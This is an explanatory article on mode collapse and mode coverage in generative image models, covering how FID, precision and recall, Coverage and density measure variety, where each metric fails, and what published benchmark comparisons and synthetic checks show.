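# Mode collapse and mode coverage in generative image models: how they are measured and why repeated sampling can hide them

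## What do mode coverage and mode collapse mean for an image generator?

An image generator turns random numbers into pictures. It should produce every kind of picture that its training data contains, or that a user's prompt allows. Researchers call each distinct kind a mode. Mode coverage is how fully the generator's output represents these modes. Mode collapse is when most of its output falls into one or a few of them, even if each picture looks good by itself.

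Prompts with two meanings make this easy to see. Morshed and Boddeti (2025), in *DiverseFlow*, gave a text-to-image model the prompt "A famous boxer" and got a small set of pictures, all of dogs. None of the pictures was wrong, because the boxer is a breed of dog, but a user who wanted the athlete would have had to try again.

Suppose the set holds four pictures, each made from its own random noise, and all four show dogs. This proves that the model can draw dogs for this prompt, but not that it cannot draw athletes. A model that drew dogs and athletes equally often would still return four dogs one time in sixteen, and a model that drew an athlete one time in ten would return four dogs about two times in three. Four dogs are therefore fair evidence against an even split, but hardly any evidence against a model that draws athletes only occasionally. More draws can give stronger evidence. In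 100 draws, Morshed and Boddeti found more than one meaning of "boxer" with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly released model, but not with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.

### How noise becomes an image

A generator starts from a source distribution, a simple random distribution that is easy to draw from. This is usually Gaussian noise, a long list of numbers that are each drawn from a bell curve. The trained network turns each draw of noise, z, into an image, G(z), where G is the whole map from noise to image. Changing the seed in an image program draws a new z. Drawing a new z for each image, without regard to the earlier images, is called independent sampling.

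Gaussian noise has a single mode. The separate modes for dogs and athletes come only from the map G, which sends some of the noise to each. The weight of a mode M is the probability that G(z) lands in M, which is the share of the noise that G sends there. A mode that receives 2% of the noise appears, on average, in one image out of fifty.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, make the trip in a single pass. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data. Training adjusts D to be right and the generator G to make D wrong:

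min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a training image and E is an average over many draws. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the generator does best by reproducing the distribution of the training data exactly, but real training is not guaranteed to reach that result. They warned that a generator trained for too long against an outdated discriminator can map too many values of z to the same image. They called this "the Helvetica scenario", and the idea of mode collapse in these models began with it.

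Training a diffusion model mixes a real image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε, as x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the amount of each, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. Flow matching, which *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) describes alongside diffusion, uses a straight-line mixture of one image and one draw of noise. The network learns a velocity, which is the direction and speed in which a partly formed image should change. To generate an image, the program solves dx/dt = v(x, t) from noise at time 0 to an image at time 1.

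The same starting noise always follows the same path to the same picture. Diffusion models can run this way too. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), modern implementations typically solve a deterministic equation, which removes the randomness along the path and leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. Any difference between two pictures for the same prompt then comes from the starting noise.

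A prompt changes the map from noise to image. As *Not all tokens contribute equally to diffusion learning* (2026) describes, a text encoder such as T5 or CLIP turns the words into a numerical representation c, which the network takes in with the half-finished image at each step. The velocity becomes v(x, t, c), and the same noise produces a different image under a different prompt. Each prompt therefore has its own distribution, which Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, write as P(X | T = t), the distribution of the image X when the prompt T is t. Sampling settings also change the map, including guidance, which pushes images to fit the prompt more strongly, so any claim about what a model covers applies to that model at particular settings.

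### Dropping, underweighting and collapse

Morshed and Boddeti also built a toy problem in which the "images" are points in a plane. The points form ten clusters, six likely and four unlikely. The example below uses the same layout to define the terms, with made-up weights of 15% for each of the six common modes and 2.5% for each of the four rare ones. The table shows this target distribution and three generators that don't match it.

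| | Mode 1 | Modes 2–6, each | Modes 7–10, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Generator with underweighting | 16.5% | 16.5% | 0.25% |
| Generator with mode dropping | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Generator with mode collapse | 91% | 1% | 1% |

Underweighting means a mode is present but has less weight than in the target. Here the rare modes have a tenth of their target weight. Mode dropping means a mode has no weight, or almost none. Mode collapse means the generator concentrates on one or a few modes.

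The collapsed generator in the table has dropped no modes, so counting modes in a large enough sample will find all ten. The generator that drops modes spreads its images evenly over the other six, so its output looks quite varied. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) also criticizes mode counts for ignoring imbalance among the modes that do appear.

They proposed a definition that puts all of these failures on one scale. Let P be the target distribution and Q the generator's. The pair shows (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of images S has probability at least δ under the target, P(S) ≥ δ, but at most ε under the generator, Q(S) ≤ ε. If S is modes 7 to 10, the generator that drops them shows (0, 0.10)-collapse and the one that underweights them shows (0.01, 0.10)-collapse. If S is modes 2 to 10, the collapsed generator shows (0.09, 0.85)-collapse, which is far worse.

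The definition also distinguishes between generators that have the same overall distance from the target. Lin and colleagues compare two generators for a target spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The first leaves out the lowest fifth of the interval. The second covers the whole interval but puts 30% of its weight in the lower half instead of 50%. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the target, meaning that 0.2 is the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator and the target assign to the same set. But the first generator shows (0, 0.2)-collapse, while the second shows only (0.12, 0.2)-collapse.

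This approach has the advantage of not needing a list of modes. Such a list is obvious for the ten handwritten digits, but not for most photographs. The prompt "a famous boxer" has two modes if only its meanings count (an athlete or a dog), and many more if a standing dog and a sleeping dog count as different. The drawback is that S can be any set, including one that no person would recognise as a kind of picture.

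### The target, the learned distribution and the pictures on the screen

Coverage is measured against a target distribution, which people often leave unstated. The target may be the training data, in which case the right share of dogs for the prompt "A famous boxer" is their share among training images with similar captions. It may also be the world, where famous boxers are overwhelmingly human, or a balance that somebody has chosen, such as half and half. If a generator matches its training data perfectly but fails badly by one of the other standards, better training on the same data will not help.

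The learned distribution is the distribution of images a trained model would produce if someone sampled it without limit at fixed settings. No one can observe all of it, and Goodfellow and colleagues listed the lack of an explicit formula for it among the disadvantages of GANs. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a new coverage score, explains that the distribution behind the real images is also unavailable, so evaluators compare a finite set of generated images with a finite set of real ones.

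A user sees a finite sample, which can look narrower than the distribution it came from. With the weights in the table, ten draws from a perfect copy of the target show 5.7 of the ten modes on average. A hundred draws from the generator with underweighting contain none of the four rare modes about 37% of the time, and those images look no different from the output of the generator that has dropped them. A huge sample can instead hide collapse, because it contains every mode even when it comes from the collapsed generator and 91% of its images are from mode 1.

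Even a determined search can fail to show whether a mode is missing or just very unlikely. Morshed and Boddeti never got a computer mouse from the prompt "a mouse", even with a method designed to make images differ from one another. They hypothesize that the model learned a much higher likelihood for the animal than for the device. If so, the model has the mode but severely underweights it, which makes little difference to someone who wants a picture of the device.

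### Coverage of a dataset and coverage of a prompt

A text-to-image model has one distribution of images for each prompt and another for its output over many prompts together, and it can do well on the second and badly on the first. For example, a generator that always makes the same picture for a given prompt would still produce dogs, athletes, kitchens and trains in roughly the right proportions across ten thousand different captions. But if it were given the prompt "a famous boxer" ten thousand times, it might return the same picture of a dog every time, even though the prompt could also mean an athlete.

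Some real models tend to behave this way. In *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish dataset-level mode dropping from a loss of diversity within each prompt. Their example is FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, a distilled model, trained to do in a few steps what a slower model does in many. Given the prompt "cat with sunglasses" and different seeds, it generated visually similar cats.

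Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, measured both levels for the image model SDXL and a distilled version of it. For the dataset level, they used FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The real images were a standard set of captioned photographs, used in place of the training data. FID was 12.74 for SDXL and 15.52 for the distilled version. For the prompt level, they generated 100 images for each of five prompts and averaged the distance between pairs using DreamSim, a measure modelled on human judgements of similarity. The average distance was 0.337 for SDXL and 0.264 for the distilled version.

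Both levels got worse, so this example doesn't cleanly separate them. The rise in FID may not reflect a loss of coverage, because FID measures both picture quality and variety. Five prompts are also a small sample. Stronger evidence comes from small add-ons that were trained on the original model to control attributes such as age or smiling, and that also worked on the distilled one. Gandikota and Bau conclude that the distilled model keeps the concepts even though its output is less varied.

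Variety in a set of images may also come from the prompts. Jalali and colleagues compared two sets of dog-and-bird pictures from the image model DALL·E 3. The first set showed many breeds and came from similar prompts. The second showed the same dog and bird in different scenes that the prompts had asked for. Two diversity scores that ignore prompts ranked the second set as more diverse. Versions that account for the prompts reversed the ranking, which seems right if the aim is to measure the variety that the model contributes.

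The prompt also determines how much variety a generator should cover. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that diversity drops markedly as prompts grow more complex. Part of that drop is appropriate, because a prompt that specifies the breed, pose and lighting allows less variety. The drop is a coverage failure only to the extent that the images vary less than the prompt allows.

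### Differences in usage

The terms developed around GANs, and their meanings never quite settled. Lin and colleagues found no agreed formal definition of mode collapse, and found that the name was used for two distinct ideas. In the first, a generator misses some of the variety in its training data, as when one trained on animal pictures never produces a lizard. In the second, two distant values of the input noise give the same picture, such as the same lizard, and either problem can happen without the other.

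*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, defines mode collapse as the generator mapping several values of the noise input z to the same output. It adds that complete collapse is rare in practice, while partial collapse is common. Partial collapse is also harder to detect. When collapse is complete, a few samples reveal it because they are all identical, as *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (2021) points out.

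The meaning of "dropping" also varies between papers. In *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), it covers modes that merely get low density, which would include underweighting. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) treats "mode drop (or collapse)" as a single term, and *CADMA* defines both words in its own technical way, so two papers that report less mode collapse may be reporting different improvements.

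"Model collapse" is different from mode collapse. It is the decline that occurs when developers train a new model on an earlier model's output, then train another on that new model's output, and so on. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) shows how mode collapse in the first generation can skew the images, with each round of retraining making the skew worse. But mode collapse can also appear in a single model trained only on real photographs.

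### Deciding when two images are alike

Identifying modes requires a way to tell whether two images are of the same kind. Comparing pixels works poorly because moving the same dog slightly to the left changes a great many pixels. Researchers therefore use a feature extractor, a pretrained network such as DINO or CLIP that turns an image into a vector, and treat the distance between vectors as a measure of how different the images are. They treat clusters of vectors as modes, so the choice of extractor partly determines which modes they find. Morshed and Boddeti got better results on ambiguous prompts with DINO than with CLIP. They suggest that CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, may place a human boxer and a boxer dog close together. That would hide the difference being measured. *CADMA* uses DINOv2, a later version of DINO, because earlier evidence indicated that its distances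 agree better with human perception. No extractor solves the problem entirely, because two images can be similar in one respect and different in another. *T-DIG* (2026) takes this point from psychology and uses it to argue against measuring diversity with a single number. Two boxer dogs in different poses are alike in breed but not in pose, and one distance cannot express both.

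## How is coverage measured against a set of real images?

A feature extractor turns each image into a vector, so a set of real images and a set of generated ones form two clouds of points. Coverage is how much of the real cloud the generated cloud overlaps. The real images usually come from a benchmark dataset such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A comparable set of real images rarely exists for a prompt like "A famous boxer", so the scores below mostly describe a model's output across a whole dataset.

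### Why FID cannot separate realism from variety

Researchers most often compare the two clouds with FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. Its feature extractor is Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The calculation keeps only two things from each cloud: the mean μ, which is its centre, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the points spread around the centre. With r for real and g for generated, the formula is

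FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term grows as the centres move apart, and the second grows as the spreads differ.

If each image had only one feature, the formula would reduce to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the means are equal and the real images have σ = 2. A generator with σ = 1, whose images vary too little, would get an FID of 1, and so would a generator with σ = 3, whose images vary too much and spread into regions where real images are rare.

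The same thing happens with real models. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) compared two GANs trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with FIDs of 32 and 29. One GAN drew realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew poor digits that appeared to cover all ten. In a more controlled test, they used only real photographs, comparing a reference set from five classes with sets from a varying number of classes. A set that lacked one of the five classes got a similar FID to a set that had all five and one extra. FID rose in both cases, so it is useful for detecting a problem but not for identifying it.

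Reducing each cloud to a mean and a covariance also discards its shape. Two tight clusters at −1 and +1 have the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve, so the FID between the clusters and the curve is zero, even though the clusters have two modes and the curve has one. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) built a two-cluster set of this kind to match the features of real photographs. With 25,000 samples, its FID was 2.00, compared with 1.99 for a second set of real photographs.

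Chen also started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs. (The real photographs scored so badly because FID runs high in small samples.) A better feature extractor would not remove this problem, because it affects any score that reduces the features to one mean and one covariance matrix, as *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) points out.

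FID is no longer a good guide to how close the best models are to real images. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), ImageNet's validation photographs get an FID of 1.68 against its training photographs, while the reported FIDs of many recent generators are about 1.5 or less. The same generators still score well behind the validation photographs when other feature extractors are used alongside Inception.

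### Precision, recall and the curve between them

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed replacing the single distance with two quantities, precision and recall. In their simplest form, precision is the probability that a generated image falls in the region where real images occur, and recall is the probability that a real image falls in the region where generated images occur. Suppose the reference set for the prompt "A famous boxer" contains both dogs and athletes. A model that generates only flawless dogs has perfect precision and poor recall. If it generates both dogs and athletes, but also many smeared figures that are neither, it has good recall and poor precision.

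Precision and recall don't measure how often the generator produces images from each part of a region. The collapsed generator in the earlier ten-mode example puts 91% of its images in one mode and 1% in each of the others. Its precision and recall are both 100%, because all its images fall within the target's modes and every mode gets some. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) makes the general objection that both can reach 100% for entirely different distributions, as long as they occupy the same region.

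The original definition avoids this by using a curve. Let P be the target distribution and Q the generator's. Q has precision α at recall β if the two can be split as

P = βC + (1 − β)P′ and Q = αC + (1 − α)Q′

where C is a distribution common to both, P′ is what the generator misses and Q′ is what it produces in excess. Different choices of C give different pairs of α and β. When the images fall into a list of modes, a simple formula traces the best pairs. For each positive number λ,

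α(λ) = Σ min(λP(m), Q(m)) and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

where the sum runs over the modes m. At λ = 1, both equal the overlap between the distributions, which is 1 minus the total variation distance.

In the ten-mode example, the target gives 15% to each of the six common modes and 2.5% to each of the four rare ones. The collapsed generator overlaps with the target by 15% on the first mode, which is common, and by 1% on each of the other nine, for a total of 24%. The precision-recall curve therefore passes through 24% precision at 24% recall. It reaches full recall only where precision is 7% (1/15), and full precision only where recall is 16% (15/91). Reporting only the highest precision and the highest recall would give the generator a perfect score, since both are 100%.

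To apply this to images, Sajjadi and colleagues pooled the real and generated vectors, sorted them into 20 clusters and compared each set's share of every cluster. Because clustering is partly random, they repeated it several times and averaged the curves. Sykes and colleagues note that practitioners have preferred two numbers because they are simpler to use and understand than a curve.

### Drawing the regions with nearest neighbours

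Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, introduced the method that most people now mean by precision and recall. They wanted to measure the two end values of the precision-recall curve, which they found clustering could not estimate reliably.

The difficulty is that a sample is only a scatter of points, and a generated image practically never lands exactly on a real one. They therefore put a ball around every point and treated all the balls together as the region that the distribution occupies. Call the real vectors X₁ to X_N and the generated vectors Y₁ to Y_M. The radius r_k of each ball is the distance from its centre to the kth nearest other point in the same set. Then

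precision = (1/M) Σ_j 1[‖Y_j − X_i‖ ≤ r_k(X_i) for some i]

recall = (1/N) Σ_i 1[‖X_i − Y_j‖ ≤ r_k(Y_j) for some j]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In words, precision is the share of generated images inside at least one real image's ball, and recall is the share of real images inside at least one generated image's ball.

Because the radius depends on the neighbours, balls are small where images are tightly packed and large where they are sparse. A fixed radius would leave holes in the sparse parts or blur the dense ones. The choice of k is a compromise between leaving gaps in the region, if k is small, and making it too big, if k is large. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used k = 3, with 50,000 images from each set because researchers already used that number for FID. They took their features from a late layer of VGG-16, another image classifier. That layer puts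 little weight on the exact layout of a picture, which they wanted because even a large sample rarely contains two images with nearly the same layout.

They tested the scores on StyleGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of faces. A setting called truncation restricts the generator's input, which gives cleaner faces that look more alike. At full truncation, recall was zero and precision was high. As they relaxed truncation, recall rose and precision fell, as expected. They also compared a version that made high-quality faces of limited variety with one that made varied faces, nearly all of them badly flawed. The two had almost the same FID, but the second had much lower precision.

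FID hid a coverage failure in another GAN, BigGAN. For ImageNet's "Lemon" and "Broccoli" classes, its recall was very low but its FID was good. Pictures of lemons don't vary much, so a generator can miss much of that variation and still stay close to the real images.

### How one stray image can fool recall

Suppose each image has a single feature, so it is a point on a line. The real images are at 0, 1, 10 and 11, in two clusters. The generated images are at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, all in the first cluster. With k = 1, the ball around each image reaches to the nearest other image in its own set.

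The balls around the generated points run from −0.2 to 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6, from 0.4 to 0.8 and from 0.6 to 1.2. They contain the real points 0 and 1 but not 10 and 11. Recall is therefore 2/4, which is correct for a generator that has missed one of two equal clusters.

If the generator also produces one image at 6, where there are no real images, that image's nearest generated neighbour is at 0.9. Its ball therefore has a radius of 5.1 and runs from 0.9 to 11.1, which includes the real points 10 and 11. This one bad image raises recall to 4/4, although the generator still produces nothing in the second cluster.

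Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, fixed this by centring the balls on the real images instead:

Coverage = (1/N) Σ_i 1[‖Y_j − X_i‖ ≤ r_k(X_i) for some j]

Coverage is the share of real images whose own ball contains at least one generated image. In the example, each real point is 1 away from its nearest real neighbour, so the balls run from −1 to 1, from 0 to 2, from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12. Only the first two contain generated points, so coverage is 2/4. Adding the stray point at 6 doesn't change this, because it is in none of the balls.

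Centring the balls on real images works better partly because generators tend to make more outliers than a dataset contains. It also limits the effect of each outlier. A real outlier gets a very large ball, but that ball only determines whether that one real image counts as covered, so it can add at most 1/N to the score. A ball centred on a stray generated image can take in any number of real images. Researchers can also compute the real images' balls once and reuse them for every model.

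Precision has the mirror-image weakness. A single real outlier has a huge ball, and any poor images inside it count as realistic. Naeem and colleagues proposed density as a replacement, which counts how many real balls contain each generated image:

density = (1/(kM)) Σ_j Σ_i 1[‖Y_j − X_i‖ ≤ r_k(X_i)]

An image in a crowded part of the real cloud lies in many balls, while one that only an outlier's ball contains adds little. Density can exceed 1, as it does in the example:

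| | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four generated points | 4/4 | 2.0 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| With the stray point at 6 | 4/5 | 1.6 | 4/4 | 2/4 |

Adding the stray point lowers both precision and density, so anyone who reports precision alongside recall has some warning. In a sample of thousands, however, a few stray points would barely lower precision.

The effect also appears in real data. Naeem and colleagues removed the outliers from StyleGAN's images of faces and bedrooms, then gradually put them back. Recall rose by more than 11% for the faces and 15% for the bedrooms, while Coverage rose by less than 2%. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) simulated mode dropping in brain scans and measured both metrics at each of the twelve layers of their feature extractor. As modes disappeared, recall rose and Coverage fell at every layer. They attribute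 the rise in recall to its use of radii from the generated set, which was itself changing.

### What Coverage measures when no mode is missing

Even a perfect generator has an expected Coverage below 100%. A real image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, among real and generated images together, are all real. If the two sets are the same size and come from the same distribution, each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so in large samples the chance that all k are real is 1/2^k and expected Coverage is 1 − 1/2^k. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 and 10,000 images from each set, which gives about 0.969. With k = 1, expected Coverage is only one half, so the 2/4 in the worked example would not be a bad score by itself. The example only illustrates how the scores change.

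Nearest-neighbour precision and recall have no such formula. When Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional bell curve, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67, so a recall of 0.67 doesn't mean that a model misses a third of the target.

By the same reasoning, underweighting a mode lowers expected Coverage. If a generator gives a mode w times its proper weight, each nearby point is real with probability 1/(1 + w), so expected Coverage within that mode is 1 − 1/(1 + w)^k. The table applies this formula to the ten-mode generators defined earlier and averages the results using the modes' target weights of 15% and 2.5%. It assumes that k = 5, that the samples are large and equal in size, and that the generator matches the real distribution within each mode, so only the mode weights can be wrong.

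| | End value of recall | Point where precision equals recall | Expected Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Underweighting | 100% | 91% | 92% |
| Mode dropping | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Mode collapse | 100% | 24% | 44% |

The end value of recall flags only the generator that has dropped modes, which is far from the worst. Coverage ranks the collapsed generator last by a wide margin, but gives it a better score than the curve does.

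An experiment by Naeem and colleagues supports this. They used real MNIST digits to imitate a generator that increasingly favours zeros. Recall did not fall until zeros made up more than 90% of the images, whereas Coverage fell gradually. Recall falls late because its radius is adaptive. As the images in a mode thin out, they lie farther apart, so their balls grow and still fill the region.

Coverage is this sensitive only if the real and generated samples are similar in size. Generating ten times as many images as there are real ones has the same effect in the formula as multiplying w by ten. A mode at a tenth of its proper weight, like each rare mode in the underweighting example, would then score the full 97% instead of 38%. A Coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without the sample sizes and k.

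### Scores on ImageNet

*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports recall for drifting models, a new kind of generator that makes an image in a single pass, like a GAN, but trains without a discriminator. During training, each generated image moves towards real images and away from other generated ones, which should help prevent the outputs from clustering together. The scores below use Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' method with 50,000 generated images at 256×256 pixels. The table doesn't name the feature extractor, and the figures for the older models come from earlier publications.

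| Model | Year | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 2018 | GAN | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | GAN | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2023 | Diffusion | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2024 | Flow | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Drifting, latent B/2 | 2026 | Drifting | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Drifting, latent L/2 | 2026 | Drifting | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Drifting, pixel B/16 | 2026 | Drifting | 0.82 | 0.56 |
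| Drifting, pixel L/16 | 2026 | Drifting | 0.81 | 0.58 |

"Latent" models generate a compressed version of the image that another network then expands, and "pixel" models generate the image directly.

Recall more than doubled between 2018 and 2026, while precision fell slightly. Recall has risen much less since 2022. BigGAN-deep has the highest precision in the table and by far the lowest recall, as one would expect from a model that makes convincing images of too few kinds. Deng and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of mode coverage at ImageNet's scale. That seems fair as a comparison with the earlier models, but the table has no row for held-out real photographs, so it doesn't show how far 0.62 is from the best possible score.

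The drifting models also show that FID can miss differences in recall. The smaller latent model and the smaller pixel model have nearly the same FID, at 1.75 and 1.76, but their recalls are 0.62 and 0.56.

*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reports Recall and Coverage for six models released between 2018 and 2023, so the scores do not rank today's systems. The features come from DINOv2, and the code comes from *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023). Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2 after finding that common scores such as FID did not match people's judgements of realism. The table of results gives no sample size for either score.

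| Model | Year | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 2021 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| LDM | 2022 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| RQ-Transformer | 2022 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| GigaGAN | 2023 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| BigGAN | 2018 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

BigGAN ranks last on both Coverage and Recall, but most of the other rankings differ. StyleGAN-XL ranks first on Coverage and ties for fourth on Recall. RQ-Transformer ties for second on Recall and ranks next to last on Coverage. RQ-Transformer's high Recall and low Coverage could come from stray images, as in the four-point example, or from the model producing most kinds of image but many of them too rarely. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

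StyleGAN-XL has a recall of 0.53 in one table and 0.74 in the other. Recall depends on the feature extractor, the sample size and k, so scores from different papers are comparable only if all three match.

Another result from Farnia and colleagues counts against treating Coverage as simply the better score. They trained StyleGAN-XL on all of ImageNet, on half of it and on a tenth. Recall fell from 0.74 to 0.59 and then to 0.42, while Coverage fell from 0.96 to 0.94 and then to 0.93. They treat both scores as confirming that variety shrinks with less training data, but the fall in Coverage is so small that few people would notice it without the Recall scores. One generated image per ball is enough for a perfect Coverage score, and a tenth of ImageNet is still about 100,000 photographs. A model trained on those may well place an image near almost every real one while producing much less variety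 around it.

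## How far can coverage scores be trusted?

Recall and Coverage can rank the same models differently. Testing more real models won't settle which score is right, because nobody knows the true coverage of a real image generator. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, instead tested the scores on artificial data, where they could work out the right answer in advance. They concluded that all current scores of this kind are flawed.

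### Checks with known answers

Each check compares a "real" set of points with a "generated" one, usually 1,000 points each from simple distributions such as bell curves. Räisä and colleagues changed the data step by step, averaged each score over ten repeats and used a program to judge the resulting curve. The purpose criterion requires the score to change in the right direction. For example, a score that should fall must end at least 0.2 below where it started. Under the bounds criterion, a score must usually come within 0.05 of the right answer when that answer is 0 or 1. Several checks ran in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and a score had to pass in all three.

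They tested six diversity scores. Two were recall and Coverage, and the other four were attempts to improve on earlier scores:

- Symmetric recall is the lower of recall and Coverage.
- Recall Cover counts a real image as covered only if its neighbourhood contains several generated images.
- Probabilistic recall, which Park and Kim (2023) introduced in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, gives every ball the same radius and gives less credit for points farther from the centre.
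- Integrated β-recall uses a single ball that holds a chosen share of the generated data, and combines the results for different shares.

Each score was tested against 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Coverage and Recall Cover passed the most, with 13 each. The table shows the purpose results for the checks that involve modes, and whether each score stabilized as the sample size increased.

| | Modes removed one by one | Modes thinned together | Modes dropped, then invented | "Mode collapse" | Settles as samples grow |
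|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Coverage | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Symmetric recall | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Recall Cover | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Probabilistic recall | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated β-recall | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the "mode collapse" check, the real data form two bell curves that move apart, and the generated data form one wide curve that covers both. An image generator would do something similar if it produced dogs, athletes and many figures in between. A score could pass by staying level, because the wide curve covers both modes, or by falling, because fewer generated points land where the real ones are dense. None of the six scores did either consistently in every dimension. This shows that the scores behave erratically, but not that they miss collapse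 in the usual sense, because the check doesn't test for concentration on one mode.

In the sample-size check, both sets fill cubes with sides of length 1 that share 20% of their volume. Each set grows from 100 to 10,000 points, and a score may vary by at most 0.05 from 1,000 points onwards. All six scores varied more than that, and none came close to the theoretically correct value of 0.2. Räisä and colleagues suspect the geometry of high-dimensional space is the cause. In 64 dimensions, cubes that share only 20% of their volume are offset by just 2.5% of a side along each dimension. Their centers are therefore about 0.2 apart, while two random points in the same cube are typically about 3.3 apart, so a score based on distance can hardly distinguish the cubes.

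Another check gives the sets a large difference in one dimension, then adds as many as 1,000 dimensions in which they are identical. All six scores failed it because the identical dimensions hide the difference. Image features often have about 1,000 dimensions, so the scores could also miss a kind of image that differs from the others in only a few features.

### Removing modes and thinning them

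Both mode-dropping checks start with identical real and generated sets of ten modes. In the first, Räisä and colleagues removed modes from the generated set one at a time until one was left. In the second, they gradually reduced nine modes' share of the generated points at the same time, so every mode kept some points until near the end.

Both recall and Coverage fall when modes disappear one by one, because no generated point remains near the missing ones. Recall does not detect when modes are only thinned out, because the balls it draws around generated points grow as those points spread out. This happened in the MNIST test by Naeem and colleagues, who devised both the removal and thinning checks. In a similar test with seven modes, *TopP&R* (2023) found that recall did not respond and that Coverage fell too slowly.

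Coverage passed the thinning check despite this because the criterion is lenient. The score has to fall by only 0.1 by the time the thinning is 95% complete, when the overlap between the two sets is down to about 15%.

Coverage also failed the invention check only narrowly. The real data in that check have five modes. The generated data start with one of these, gain the other four, and then gain five that don't exist in the real data. The generated set stays at 1,000 points, so adding the invented modes halves the number of points in the real ones. The earlier formula for expected Coverage gives a fall from about 0.97 to about 0.87, and the purpose criterion allows a fall of 0.1.

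### Do the checks apply to photographs?

Räisä and colleagues tested the scores on simple data, such as bell curves, so that they could isolate one fault at a time and know the right answer. Photographs are much more complicated, so a score that fails these tests might still work on images. But they argue that a score that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They accept that some of their checks may be irrelevant or flawed, but think that far too many would have to be wrong for any of the scores to be reliable.

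Later tests on real photographs only partly matched the results on artificial data. *CADMA* removed images from nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs, and found that recall and Coverage stayed too high, as they had on artificial data. But probabilistic recall, which had the largest error of nine scores on the artificial data, had the fourth smallest on the photographs. A bad result on artificial data is therefore a reason to test a score on images before discarding it.

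Individual pass or fail results also deserve little weight. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) reran the checks with the original code, and seven results changed. They traced the changes to random seeds that differ between sessions.

### Why one image can count as full coverage

A more basic problem is that recall and Coverage test whether a neighbourhood contains any images, not whether it contains enough. Suppose the reference images for "a famous boxer" are three dogs, at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and three athletes, at 10, 11 and 12. With k = 1, the ball around each reference image has a radius of 1. A generator produces five dogs, at 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8, and one athlete, at 11.

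That one athlete lies in the balls of all three real athletes, so Coverage is 6/6. Recall is also 6/6, because the generated athlete has no close neighbours and so its ball is huge. But athletes make up a sixth of the output instead of half, and the generator's overlap with the target is 4/6.

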